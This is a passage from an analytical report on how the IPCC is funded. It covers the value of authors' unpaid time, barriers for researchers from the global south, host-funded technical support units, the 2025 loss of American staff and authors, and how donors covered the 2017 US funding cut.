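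Working Group I's leaders recommended that the IPCC set up a fund to pay for at least one full-time chapter scientist per chapter. One for each of the 13 chapters in their own report, at CHF 100,000 a year each, would cost CHF 1.3 million a year, nearly a fifth of what the Trust Fund spent in 2025. Funding chapter scientists for all three working groups would cost considerably more.

### What the time is worth

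A rough valuation of AR7's authors and review editors needs only their number, the time each gives and the cost of employing them. For a middle case, suppose that all 664 spend 15 per cent of their working time on the report for three years:

- Time: 664 × 15% × 3 years = 299 person-years
- Value: 299 × CHF 100,000 = CHF 29.9 million

This amounts to 5.4 months each, which fits the IPCC's "several months". The low case assumes three months each, and the high case assumes nine months for everyone, which Ebi mentioned as the upper end for coordinating lead authors.

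| Case | Months per person | Person-years | Cost of a person-year (CHF) | Total (CHF million) | Per year over three years (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 166 | 80,000 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 299 | 100,000 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| High | 9 | 498 | 120,000 | 59.8 | 19.9 |

The middle case falls to about CHF 22 million if employing the 280 AR7 authors at institutions in the global south costs CHF 40,000 a year each instead of 100,000. That count comes from Tandon (2025), *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, which defines the global south as Latin America, Africa, and most of Asia and Oceania.

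But the table leaves out everyone who isn't an author or review editor. Suppose each Working Group has 440 outside contributors who give a week each, and AR7 receives as many comments as AR6 did (206,478), each taking 15 minutes. These contributions and comments would together add roughly 59 person-years, or CHF 6 million. Chapter scientists, the Bureau and special report authors would add more.

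The Trust Fund spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, so the writing time is probably worth more than that, but not many times more. In the low case it is worth less. If the IPCC had to pay for that time itself, its annual spending in the middle case would rise to about CHF 17 million, roughly two and a half times the present level. Governments could easily afford that, but they would still have to agree on it by consensus, and employers would still have to release their staff.

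### Who can afford to take part

Unpaid work is easiest for people whose employers can spare them. A researcher with a heavy teaching load and no assistants has less time to give than an equally expert colleague at a well-funded institute. The best evidence that this affects the reports comes from the roles the bureaus do not fill.

Africans made up 9 per cent of the authors and review editors that Working Group I selected for AR6, but only 2 per cent of the contributing authors, whom chapter teams recruit themselves. Europe's share was 39 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second. The United States supplied 105 contributing authors, China 26 and Brazil 9. Of the 29 chapter scientists, 17 worked in Europe and only six in developing countries. In 80 per cent of the replies to the follow-up survey, coordinating lead authors said they had hired current or former students or colleagues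 from their own institution, and in only 16 per cent did they say they had advertised.

Where the bureaus do choose, participation has become much more even. According to Tandon's two analyses, the share of authors from institutions in the global south rose from 11 per cent in the first assessment to 38 per cent in AR6 and 42 per cent in AR7. The IPCC's own figure for AR7, 51 per cent, uses a different grouping of countries. Half of AR7's authors are citizens of global south countries, about 50 more than work there. Many of these citizens have employers in richer countries. Of the 59 AR7 authors who work in Britain, for example, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile.

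The first assessment had roughly 100 authors, of whom eight were women. Women make up 46 per cent of AR7's authors. In the task group's survey, 39 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men said that others had ignored them because of their gender, and 40 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men said that they had seen someone else take credit for their ideas. Masson-Delmotte has also said that women put themselves forward less often than men and are less well represented in senior roles.

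Language is another obstacle, since the authors work in English. Only 65 per cent of the task group's respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Roughly 11 of the about 13,500 references in Working Group I's AR6 volume are in languages other than English. Connors and colleagues found that a fifth of respondents had considered non-English literature in their chapters, so authors read more of it than they cited.

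Authors also need access to journals, and poorer universities can't always pay for subscriptions. UNEP provides a library for authors from developing countries, but only 3 per cent of those who answered the question in the Working Group I survey had used it. Most said their own institution gave them enough access, while some found UNEP's collection inadequate. For AR7, the IPCC has also arranged wider access to the American Geophysical Union's publications.

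Travel funding, budgeted at CHF 4,000 per journey, gets an author to a meeting but doesn't pay for their work in the months between meetings. Roberts saw involvement drop during AR6, particularly among authors who were under the most pressure and had the fewest resources. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on three earlier assessments, used to joke that climate change was his hobby, because no Brazilian source funded his work on it.

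Moving meetings online would save the Trust Fund money but disadvantage authors from developing countries. They were significantly less likely than others to see benefits in virtual working, and they preferred to meet in person for work across the Working Groups. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author, told Inside Climate News that the uncertainty caused by delays in settling AR7's timetable could exclude researchers, especially from the global south. An author who can't say when the work will end will find it harder to get an employer's permission.

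### Does unpaid work protect independence?

A good argument for not paying authors is that someone who gets no wage from the IPCC can't lose it by disagreeing with a co-chair or a government delegation, and no donor to the Trust Fund can threaten an author's income by withholding a contribution. The authors also have many different employers. The employer with the most authors in AR7, the agricultural research network CGIAR, has 13 of the 664, or 2 per cent.

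But authors still depend on the employers who pay them, some of which have a strong interest in what the reports contain. Tandon found that 13 AR7 authors work at Saudi institutions, five of them at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center and one at the oil company Saudi Aramco. They may be excellent choices, since an assessment of how to cut emissions needs people who understand the oil industry. Still, their employers could pressure them in a way the IPCC can't, and the same problem would arise with AI experts employed by the companies they assess.

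A wage from the IPCC would help poorer institutions take part, but it would also make hundreds of scientists dependent on a fund that governments fill voluntarily. Money for chapter scientists or replacement teaching, given to the institutions that need it, would avoid most of that dependence because lead authors would still earn nothing from the IPCC. Having many employers probably matters more for independence than the absence of a wage, because no single employer can then control a chapter. This protection is weaker when one government employs a large share of a country's experts, as the United States showed in 2025.

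### American authors without their government

Until 2025 the US government nominated American authors and paid for their travel. PI-CASC's *Open Call for Author Nominations* (September 2024) announced that the State Department and the US Global Change Research Program were looking for authors for the IPCC's report on cities. The research program coordinates climate research across 15 federal agencies and had paid for scientists to attend IPCC meetings.

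In February 2025 the Trump administration sent no delegation to the IPCC session in Hangzhou. NASA also stopped one of its participants from attending, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). When nominations for AR7 opened soon afterward, the State Department made none.

American universities could step in because several were already IPCC observers, which can nominate experts. Ten institutions, including Princeton, Yale, Rutgers and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, founded the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March, and the AGU hosted it. Researchers nominated themselves through an online portal, and in April the alliance sent the IPCC 284 names, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* (a statement on the same page gives the number as 282).

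At first the alliance, USAA-IPCC, offered only nominations. It told applicants in a set of slides that it was not committing to pay for travel or subsistence. Kevin Gurney, an atmospheric scientist who went to Osaka that March to begin work on the cities report, told Inside Climate News that he would pay his own way if he had to. The AGU and the alliance later raised money for travel. By the first AR7 authors' meeting, in Paris in December, US philanthropies were paying for travel and subsistence for nearly 50 American authors, according to Jim Skea in AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role* (2025).

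Skea said that US observer organisations had nominated these authors. If they all came from the alliance's list, about 18 per cent of its nominees were selected, the same as for nominees worldwide. At the Trust Fund's standard rate, sending 50 people to one meeting costs CHF 200,000, or CHF 800,000 for all four planned meetings. Their universities kept paying their salaries, so the philanthropies had to replace only the funding for attending meetings, which was the smaller expense.

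The authors also stayed when the US government announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC altogether. The alliance said at the time that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would continue as authors, review editors and committee members. It had also nominated 33 people for a methodology report on removing and storing carbon dioxide.

Whether the United States has lost authors depends on who is counted. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that American numbers had held up since AR6, and the same article gives 46 American authors for AR7. Tandon counts 55 people at US institutions, down from 74 in AR6, or from 10 to 8 per cent of all authors. The US share had been shrinking long before 2025, from almost 30 per cent in the first assessment, as more scientists from other countries joined. McElwee said she wasn't worried about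 a smaller number, because it had made room for others.

The loss of donated time is clearest among US federal scientists, whose employer can order them to stop working on IPCC assessments. Tandon reports that the administration gave this order to staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA had supplied more authors than any other institution over the IPCC's first six assessments, including eight for AR6. It has one for AR7, and the IPCC's list gives that author's retirement date as 30 April 2025.

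## Technical support units paid for by host governments

Working Group III also lost nine of the ten people in its technical support unit (TSU) when the US government changed its policy in 2025, because US public money had paid for them. A TSU usually depends on one or two governments, while a report's authors have hundreds of employers.

### From outline to publication

A longtime contributor called TSUs the "core machinery" of a Working Group in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*.

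Much of a TSU's work is organising meetings. Experts drafted the outlines of the three AR7 volumes in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, with Working Group III as the local host. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2025), the head of the group's TSU had visited two months earlier to meet Malaysian officials and the hotel's managers. Seven of the unit's American staff worked at the meeting, which drew about 230 experts from 70 countries.

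The TSU also does the preparatory work for selecting authors. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) says that the group had 1,211 nominations when the call closed on 17 April 2025. Within four days the TSU had compiled them, produced statistics and sorted the nominees by expertise, using keywords that the group's bureau had agreed on. Bureau members then spent almost six weeks ranking the candidates and settled on 222 authors and review editors in early July.

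Once the authors start writing, the TSU plans their meetings, collects their chapters and manages the reviews. For the first draft of Working Group III's AR6 volume, 2,154 experts registered as reviewers and 825 of them sent comments, according to the IPCC's *Progress Report AR6 WGIII* (2021). That gave the TSU 21,703 comments to collate for the authors. For AR7, the secretariat worked with Working Group II's TSU on a review platform for the cities report, and has since designed a system for all three Working Group volumes.

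Either TSUs or coordinating lead authors also recruit contributing authors and chapter scientists, according to the British government guidance *Contributing to the IPCC*. Chapter scientists have better support than they had in AR6. Two scientific organisations ran a call for early-career researchers from developing countries, with money from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2026), the call supplied 17 chapter scientists for the group's 15 chapters, and other sources fund three more.

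The work is heaviest near the end. The IPCC's *Working Group III contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report* (2022) lists the last stages of that volume:

- November 2021 to January 2022: final government review
- January 2022: webinars for governments
- February to March 2022: last drafting meeting for the summary
- March to April 2022: approval session, followed by preparation for publication

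Working Group III also drew on staff in Asheville, North Carolina, who had worked on the US government's climate assessments. They were on call for editing, graphics and web development, tested tools for authors, and helped plan data management for AR7.

Some TSU staff also check the science. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, a book chapter, describes a scientist in Working Group I's TSU during the third assessment. She scheduled the work, facilitated meetings and supported the chair. She also helped write the technical summary and spoke of "making sure the science is ok".

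The Task Force's TSU has a more permanent job, supporting the Task Force's inventory software and a database of emission factors, which convert an activity such as burning a tonne of coal into an amount of gas. The IPCC's *Progress Report TFI* (2026) also describes TSU staff promoting both at a conference on monitoring forests.

### Co-chairs and their governments

Each Working Group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) quotes Jim Skea as saying, about funding, that the co-chair from the developed country is "supposed to bring support for a TSU with them".

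That expectation probably narrows the field of candidates, because a scientist from a rich country whose government won't pay for staff is at a serious disadvantage, however good their research. Scientists from developing countries don't have to bring a unit, so the pairing keeps half of the posts open to countries that can't afford a unit.

In AR7, though, the governments of both co-chairs host part of each unit. The IPCC listed these hosts for the first half of 2025:

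| Unit | Hosts | Known staff or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | China, France | No amount listed |
| Working Group II | Netherlands, Singapore | No amount listed |
| Working Group III | Malaysia, United States, Germany | Ten staff in early 2025; US commitment of about $1.5 million; CHF 904,508 in earmarked money for Malaysia |
| Task Force on inventories | Japan, Pakistan | CHF 1.0 to 1.4 million a year from Japan since 2014 |

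Germany is the exception, as it has no co-chair in Working Group III and joined after the American staff had left. The United States is still on the list because its contract ran until February.

Similarly, the UK supports the office of the IPCC Chair, Skea, who is British. In Hangzhou, the UK announced a further contribution of about £115,000, according to the IPCC's draft report of the session (2026).

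### What Japan pays

Japan's support for the inventories unit is much better documented than any other host's, because the money goes through the IPCC's accounts. Since 2014 the IPCC has treated the payments as a pass-through, handling the money without counting it as income. It therefore leaves them out of the Trust Fund's totals and lists them only in a note to its table of contributions.

| Year | CHF million |
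|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25 |
| 2015 | 1.26 |
| 2016 | 1.24 |
| 2017 | 1.32 |
| 2018 | 1.29 |
| 2019 | 1.38 |
| 2020 | 1.29 |
| 2021 | 1.24 |
| 2022 | 1.03 |
| 2023 | 0.98 |
| 2024 | 0.99 |

These payments add up to CHF 13.3 million. With the CHF 28.0 million that Japan sent up to 2013, the unit has received CHF 41.2 million. Adding Japan's ordinary contributions to the Trust Fund brings Japan's total to CHF 47.3 million, not far below what the United States has given in cash.

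Japan's payments, measured in Swiss francs, fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The yen weakened sharply against the franc in those years, so Japan probably cut its support by much less in yen, if at all. The weaker yen matters little to a unit that spends most of its money in Japan, but it would greatly reduce the value of a yen contribution to the Trust Fund, which pays its bills in francs.

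If each of the other three units costs about as much as Japan's, the four together cost CHF 3.9 million to 5.5 million a year, or 57 to 80 per cent of what the Trust Fund spent in 2025. The estimate is crude because the units do different work and Japan's figure omits whatever Pakistan provides.

The one American figure is similar in size. *NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025), a news report, says that the Biden administration had committed roughly $1.5 million to the Working Group III unit, but doesn't say for how long. Divided among nine people, that is about $167,000 each, which would pay for perhaps a year of specialist staff in the United States.

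Japan is a reliable host, but it doesn't cover all of the Task Force's costs. The Trust Fund's revised 2025 budget includes CHF 176,800 for the Task Force's inventory software, emission factor database and new website.

### How Working Group III lost its American staff

In late January 2025, Working Group III told governments that its TSU had "taken shape". Five people worked in Washington, at the US Global Change Research Program. The technical staff were in Asheville, and an administrator worked at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, in the home country of the other co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. The group planned to hire three more people in Malaysia to complete the unit.

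Three weeks later, most of the unit stopped work. NASA managed the research program's contracts, and its leadership decided to end the TSU's contract. A spokesperson cited guidance "to eliminate non-essential consulting contracts". Keating and colleagues, drawing on other news reports, write that from 14 February the staff still had their jobs but could not work for the IPCC. Nine of the unit's ten people were US personnel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

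The American co-chair, Kate Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist, and she missed the Hangzhou session that month. In March she lost her job at NASA, and Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* reported that it was unclear whether she would continue as co-chair. But the Panel had elected her, so losing her job did not remove her as co-chair. In August Skea said "we see no route to her leaving that role in the future", as Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reported. A co-chair can therefore stay on after her government withdraws the support she was expected to bring.

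Skea told Keating and colleagues that there was no "comparable circumstance" in the IPCC's history. In the same article Frank Jotzo, an Australian economist who had been a lead author on two earlier assessments, predicted that other developed countries would pay for the unit and put its staff either in their own countries or in Malaysia. He was largely right, but it took time:

- May 2025: a new head of science started work in Germany.
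- August 2025: the group established two operations posts in Luxembourg.
- October 2025: a senior scientist joined the Malaysian office, nine months after the group had advertised the post.
- March 2026: the group was still hiring for the two posts in Luxembourg.

The Malaysian post was planned before the cut, so in 13 months the group had reported only one new appointment to replace nine people. Staff at Singapore Management University, which houses part of Working Group II's TSU, also helped with the author portal and other software, and the secretariat built a dashboard for the group's authors.

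Working Group III still kept pace with the others. It chose its authors in July, held its first lead author meeting with the other two groups in December, and received a preliminary draft of every chapter on time. The co-chairs may understate the strain, since they write these progress reports and have little reason to report problems. Still, a Working Group can evidently lose most of its staff early in a cycle and keep working. Losing them during the final government review, or just before an approval session, would probably do much more damage.

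### Earmarked money for the Malaysian office

The Malaysian office survived because donor countries pay most of its costs under a memorandum of agreement, though Malaysia hosts it. The United States, Norway and New Zealand had helped to set it up before the cut. Australia and Sweden joined them in 2025.

These governments earmark their contributions for the office and pay them into the Trust Fund. The secretariat then gives the money its own budget line. In a version of the budget from August 2025, the IPCC (2025) put that line at CHF 620,575. By October it had grown by almost half, to CHF 904,508, and covered contributions from several years:

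| Donor | Years of the contributions |
|---|---|
| Australia | 2025 |
| New Zealand | 2024 and 2025 |
| Norway | 2024 and 2025 |
| Sweden | 2025 |
| United States | 2023 and 2024 |

The total is therefore not a yearly cost, and only part of it can be a response to the loss of the American staff. The budget doesn't list how much each government gave for the office. It labels only one payment separately, CHF 96,219 from Australia, which arrived in June 2025.

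That payment was all Australia had given the Trust Fund in the first half of the year, compared with CHF 157,097 in 2024. If donors are relabelling money they would have given anyway, the money for a TSU comes out of the travel budget. The CHF 904,508 would pay for 226 journeys at the standard rate. But some of it may be money that governments would not have given for general purposes, since rescuing a particular office is easier to explain at home.

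The United States had paid for both the staff in Washington and part of the office in Malaysia. NASA ended funding for the Washington staff with one decision, but earlier US contributions to the Malaysian office were still in the Trust Fund's budget eight months later. A new government can cancel a contract for staff at home much more easily than it can recover cash from an international fund. For an assessment that has to outlast several elections, a modest sum paid in advance may be more useful than a larger team on a national payroll.

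Working Group III has since widened its support. In October 2025 it thanked seven governments for supporting its TSU, and by March 2026 it had added Ireland and Singapore to the list. Both lists still include the United States. Having more donors makes the unit's funding more secure, but it gives the co-chairs more agreements to negotiate and staff in more time zones to manage.

### The Data Distribution Centre

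The IPCC also relies on hosts to store its data. Its Data Distribution Centre keeps the data behind the reports available for others to check and reuse. Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States host the centre in kind, and a task group of experts oversees it.

In Hangzhou the task group presented a plan for 2025 and 2026 that would cost about CHF 270,000. The centre would design a better way to move data from authors to the archive, prepare training material, store the data from the cities report, and maintain its catalogue and the online atlas from AR6. The estimate was lower than an earlier one because the hosts had offered more in-kind support.

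The centre needed cash because hosting doesn't cover all of these tasks. A national data centre can absorb the cost of storing files alongside its own collections, but it has less reason to train authors from other countries or redesign a procedure that all three Working Groups will use. The Panel approved the plan for 2025 and put the money in that year's budget, although the Trust Fund had spent none of it by the end of June.

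Even that sum did not cover looking after Working Group I's data. The task group was still searching for institutions to archive the data behind the working group's figures. It also needed an archive for output from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run comparable climate simulations. These datasets are very large, so any institution that volunteered would take on a considerable expense.

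The Trottier Family Foundation, a Canadian charity, paid CHF 23,644 in each of 2023 and 2024 and CHF 21,582 in 2025, which together would cover about a quarter of the plan. As of mid-2025, the IPCC had not yet met the conditions attached to the first two payments.

The proposed 2026 budget reduced the task group's allocation by CHF 130,000, and the secretariat assumes in later projections that the fund will stop paying for the centre. The centre would then depend on foundations and its four hosts, including the United States.

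### Whether hosts gain influence

A government that funds a TSU pays the staff who sort nominations, prepare meetings and sometimes work on the text. It could in principle use those staff to favour its own experts or soften a finding it dislikes.

A host government would find it difficult to slant the text. The IPCC publishes review comments and the authors' replies, so a reviewer's objection to a slanted passage becomes public. The host is also only one of many delegations that approve the summary.

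Influence is harder to trace at the earlier stages. Someone who decides how to group 1,211 nominees, or which of them appear together on a list, can affect who gets chosen without writing any of the report. The main protection is that the TSU doesn't make the selection. In Working Group III, the bureau agreed on the keywords, and its members ranked the nominees independently before they met. Those members come from many countries, and the two co-chairs answer to different governments, so favouring one country's experts would take a good deal of cooperation from people with no reason to help.

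The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy applies to TSU staff as well as authors, and the Working Groups report on it every year. Disclosure forms help find private interests, such as shares in an energy company, but they do less about staff's dependence on a host government for their salaries, because everyone already knows about it.

On balance, the safeguards make it hard for a host to slant a report, but they do little to stop it from withdrawing its support. Paired co-chairs could also protect a Working Group against a withdrawal if both their governments supported similar numbers of staff. In Working Group III, nine of the ten staff were on the American side, so the second host could keep only a small office open. The risk is greater where a single government hosts the whole secretariat, as Britain does for the International AI Safety Report.

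## The United States cut of 2017 and how the gap was filled

The Trust Fund was already shrinking when the United States, its largest donor, stopped paying. Its cash balance had fallen from CHF 13.4 million in 2010 to CHF 5.8 million at the start of 2017 because the IPCC spent more than it received in most of those years.

### The deficit before the cut

Recorded contributions fell from an average of CHF 5.6 million a year in 2010 to 2013 to CHF 4.4 million a year in 2014 to 2016. In a report of August 2017, the IPCC blamed the fall on the aftermath of the financial crisis. It counted 35 contributors across 2008 and 2009, and 24 across 2014 and 2015.

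Much of the fall in income came from the way the accounts record multi-year pledges. Germany's pledge of CHF 1.4 million, for example, appears entirely in 2011, although Germany paid it in four instalments up to 2014. Counting each payment in the year it arrived, using the dates in the notes to the accounts, gives an average of CHF 5.1 million a year for 2010 to 2013, CHF 5.1 million in both 2014 and 2015, and CHF 4.7 million in 2016. Donors were therefore paying about as much as before until the year before the cut.

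The IPCC's spending had already been reducing its cash balance by nearly CHF 1.3 million a year, but savings from earlier decades made this easy to ignore. AR6 would cost even more because the Panel had added three special reports and a methodology report to the usual volumes. The IPCC budgeted CHF 54.9 million for the seven years from 2016 to 2022, or 7.8 million a year.

### The task group on financial stability

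At its session in Guadalajara in March 2017, the Panel set up a task group on financial stability, led by IPCC vice-chairs Thelma Krug of Brazil and Youba Sokona of Mali. According to the IPCC's *Ad-Hoc Task Group on Financial Stability (ATG-Finance)*, the group was to look for stable funding in the medium and long term. A separate campaign was to raise enough money for AR6.

By August the two problems had merged. The group's worst case for 2017 assumed an income of CHF 2.6 million, slightly more than all donors except the United States had given the year before:

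- Opening balance: CHF 5.8 million
- Income: CHF 2.6 million
- Approved budget: CHF 8.3 million
- Left at the end of 2017: CHF 0.1 million

If the same income is set against the budgets up to 2022, the fund ends the cycle about CHF 26 million in debt.

The projection was too pessimistic about timing because it assumed that the IPCC would spend its whole budget. The group acknowledged in its report that spending was usually lower. The IPCC spent about CHF 5.8 million in 2017 and CHF 6.1 million in 2018, excluding in-kind services. With an income of CHF 2.6 million a year, the fund would have ended 2017 with CHF 2.6 million and run out during 2018, about a year later than projected.

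The group presented eight funding options to the Panel in Montreal that September. They were larger voluntary contributions; assessed dues; a mixture of the two; crowdfunding; pledging events for governments; and money from research institutions and philanthropies, from UN bodies and development banks, and from companies. Some of the analysis was thin. For example, the group calculated that crowdfunding would raise about $150 million a year if 1 per cent of the world's people each gave $2, but that would take some 75 million donors, and the Trust Fund has only ever had one individual donor.

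The group's simulation of dues was more useful. It divided the 2017 budget of CHF 8.3 million among the members by the scale that the WMO uses for its own dues:

| Member | Simulated dues for 2017 (CHF) | Recorded contribution in 2016 (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,806,430 | 1,964,000 |
| Japan | 795,263 | 162,000 |
| China | 650,215 | 9,820 |
| Germany | 525,174 | 321,859 |
| France | 400,132 | 87,273 |
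| Norway | 70,023 | 57,887 |

The United States had been giving only slightly more than its share of a full budget. It supplied 45 per cent of the money in 2016 because most other large economies gave far less than their shares.

The Panel chose none of the new options in Montreal. It extended the group's mandate and asked it to consult governments. According to the group's next report to the IPCC, only 22 governments had ranked the options by the end of February 2018. Fifteen of them ranked larger voluntary contributions first. One of these was Saudi Arabia, which had not contributed since before 2010. Only Sweden and Mongolia ranked dues first. The group said it had too few answers to recommend anything.

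A second questionnaire, on what kept governments from contributing, drew 12 replies. These were more informative, and some of the obstacles that the IPCC listed were surprisingly mundane:

- Some finance ministries found it hard to release money without an invoice, and the IPCC did not routinely send one.
- Some governments budget one year at a time and cannot promise more.
- One government said that other members' failure to pay discouraged it from giving more.

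The secretariat could solve the first problem by sending invoices to governments that asked for them. The co-chairs also suggested hiring an outside expert to study the remaining options. By then the Panel had concluded that the IPCC's financial outlook for the next few years had improved, which removed most of the pressure to change how it raised money.

### What the United States stopped paying

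Brenda Ekwurzel, a climate scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that the US budget enacted for 2017 contained nothing for the IPCC. The State Department requested nothing for 2018 either. A House of Representatives spending bill also left the IPCC out, and its summary listed the organisation among "controversial or unnecessary programs".

Even so, some money came back before the administration left office. The donor table that the IPCC published for the Lima session shows these contributions:

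| Year | Recorded US contribution (CHF million) | Shortfall against 2016 (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | – |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| 2022 | 1.40 | 0.57 |

Congress decides what the US government may spend, so it can fund a body that the president wants to drop. It probably did this for the IPCC from 2018 on, though the IPCC's accounts do not show which appropriation each payment came from. Nearly all of the contribution recorded for 2019 arrived in 2020, so the United States paid only about CHF 2,400 in 2019 and CHF 1.1 million in 2020.

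US contributions rose again under President Biden but stayed well below their old level. From 2017 to 2022, the United States gave CHF 7.6 million less than if it had kept paying the 2016 amount. About two thirds of that shortfall came from 2017 to 2019, when the IPCC had most of its special reports to write.

### Who paid more in 2017

Other donors reacted quickly. Their recorded contributions rose from CHF 2.4 million in 2016 to 4.6 million in 2017, so the total rose by 5 per cent in the year of the cut. The IPCC's *Resource Mobilization* (2018) includes a dated list of the money that arrived that year. Six donors account for most of the increase:

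| Donor | Paid in 2016 (CHF thousand) | Paid in 2017 (CHF thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 233 | 754 |
| Norway | 58 | 687 |
| Switzerland | 100 | 465 |
| Sweden | 80 | 393 |
| United Kingdom | 139 | 294 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 163 |

Together they paid CHF 2.1 million more than in 2016, which was enough to replace the American contribution. This included CHF 200,000 that Switzerland paid early for 2018. Ireland and Monaco contributed for the first time, but added only about CHF 208,000 between them.

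Nearly three quarters of the year's money came in after June. The EU's largest payment arrived in late September, shortly after the Montreal session, and Norway's in late November. The appeals made in those months may not have prompted the payments, since donors tend to pay late in the year anyway, and the Netherlands had already announced in June that it would double its contribution in response to the US decision.

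Climate Home's *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap* named six donors that, according to people at the Montreal session, were willing to give more: the European Commission, Australia, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. The EU and Switzerland gave more for several years, and Japan raised its contribution by half from 2018. South Korea's payments hardly changed. The UK gave more in 2017 but then returned to roughly its 2016 level, and Australia gave less in every year from 2017 to 2022 than it had in 2016.

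### Contributions by year of payment

Recorded contributions fell from CHF 13.8 million in 2018 to 4.1 million in 2020, but neither figure reliably indicates how much the IPCC could spend. The 2018 total includes later instalments from France and Denmark, and smaller sums that Canada, Russia, South Korea and others paid afterwards.

Readers can correct for this using the notes to the accounts. But when the IPCC receives a conditional payment, the contribution figures also leave it out until the IPCC has done the work. Until then, the accounts list it as deferred revenue.

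The audited accounts offer a way to estimate everything that arrived. Start with recorded contributions, add any fall in unpaid pledges (or subtract a rise), then add any rise in deferred revenue (or subtract a fall). The IPCC's *Audit of 2020 financial statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2021) gives the figures for that year:

- Recorded contributions: CHF 4.14 million
- Fall in unpaid pledges: CHF 0.94 million
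- Rise in deferred revenue: CHF 5.47 million
- Cash received: CHF 10.55 million

The same calculation for 2017 gives CHF 5.04 million, within 1 per cent of the 5.07 million on the secretariat's list of receipts. The table compares the three measures with spending (excluding services in kind), all in CHF million. The accounts also cover a small scholarship fund, so the balances are slightly too high for the Trust Fund alone.

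| Year | Recorded | Moved to year of payment | All cash received | Spending | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.4 | 4.7 | – | – | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2018 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 2019 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 9.6 | – | – | – |

The 2018 peak disappears when contributions are counted in the year they were paid. Cash received rose from about CHF 5 million in 2017 to 8 million in 2018 and then stayed above 7 million. In early 2018 the IPCC was trying to raise CHF 38.4 million for the rest of the cycle, from 2018 to 2022. It received CHF 38.7 million in those years, excluding conditional money still held as a liability.

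The large difference in 2020 is about CHF 4.7 million that donors had paid for work the IPCC had not yet done. Most of it probably came from the EU. The IPCC recorded no new EU contribution in 2020 but CHF 5.7 million over the next three years, which is consistent with the EU paying early and the IPCC gradually meeting the EU's conditions. At least some EU money came from research grants, since a list of receipts in IPCC (2019) includes a payment of CHF 447,792 labelled with the abbreviation for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time.

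### Macron's promise

At the UN climate talks in Bonn in November 2017, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europe must cover America's share of the IPCC's budget. He guaranteed that from 2018 the panel would "not be short a single euro", according to The Citizen's *France, Europe come to aid of UN climate panel*.

France paid about CHF 0.94 million in 2018 and CHF 1.17 million in each of the next four years, a total of CHF 5.60 million. Over the same five years, the United States paid CHF 5.61 million less than it would have if it had kept giving its 2016 amount each year. France had been giving about CHF 150,000 a year before, so its extra money covered about 86 per cent of the shortfall. The IPCC also recorded CHF 4.3 million from the EU for those years.

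So Macron kept his promise, at least for the American share. It helped that the United States resumed paying. If it had given nothing until 2022, the gap for those five years would have been CHF 9.8 million, and French and EU money together would only just have covered it, even counting what both would have given anyway. France also did not help fill the gap in 2017, when it paid about CHF 87,000, the same as the year before.

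Macron's speech may have encouraged others. At a summit in Paris that December, Mexico's president joined him in supporting stable funding for the IPCC. Mexico had previously given the fund a total of CHF 44,000. It contributed CHF 477,000 for 2018 but had given nothing more by mid-2025.

### Savings before and during the pandemic

The IPCC also tried to spend less. In a March 2018 budget paper, it cut about CHF 590,000 from that year's planned meeting costs. Most of the cut came from sessions in Paris and South Korea, where the host governments would pay for more of the arrangements. The secretariat moved most Executive Committee meetings online and was trying to persuade hosts to pay for interpretation too. These savings partly shifted costs from the Trust Fund to host governments.

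The IPCC budgeted CHF 7.86 million for 2018. Its *Audit of 2018 financial statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2020) reports spending of CHF 5.60 million. The unspent CHF 2.26 million was more than the United States had given in 2016, but the IPCC routinely underspends its budgets, so it would be wrong to count this as a response to the cut.

The fund spent CHF 2.8 million on travel in 2017, 3.0 million in 2018 and 3.9 million in 2019, when authors were finishing two special reports and the methodology report while work continued on the main volumes. The pandemic then stopped most in-person meetings, and travel spending fell to CHF 741,000 in 2020 and CHF 128,000 in 2021.

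Spending on individual meetings fell abruptly when they moved online. The plenary session in Paris in February 2020 cost CHF 516,000, and the next one, held online, cost about CHF 1,000. Working Group II spent CHF 270,000 on its third lead author meeting, held before the pandemic. Working Group III had the same budget of CHF 460,000 but met online and spent CHF 20,000.

How much the IPCC saved depends on what it would otherwise have spent:

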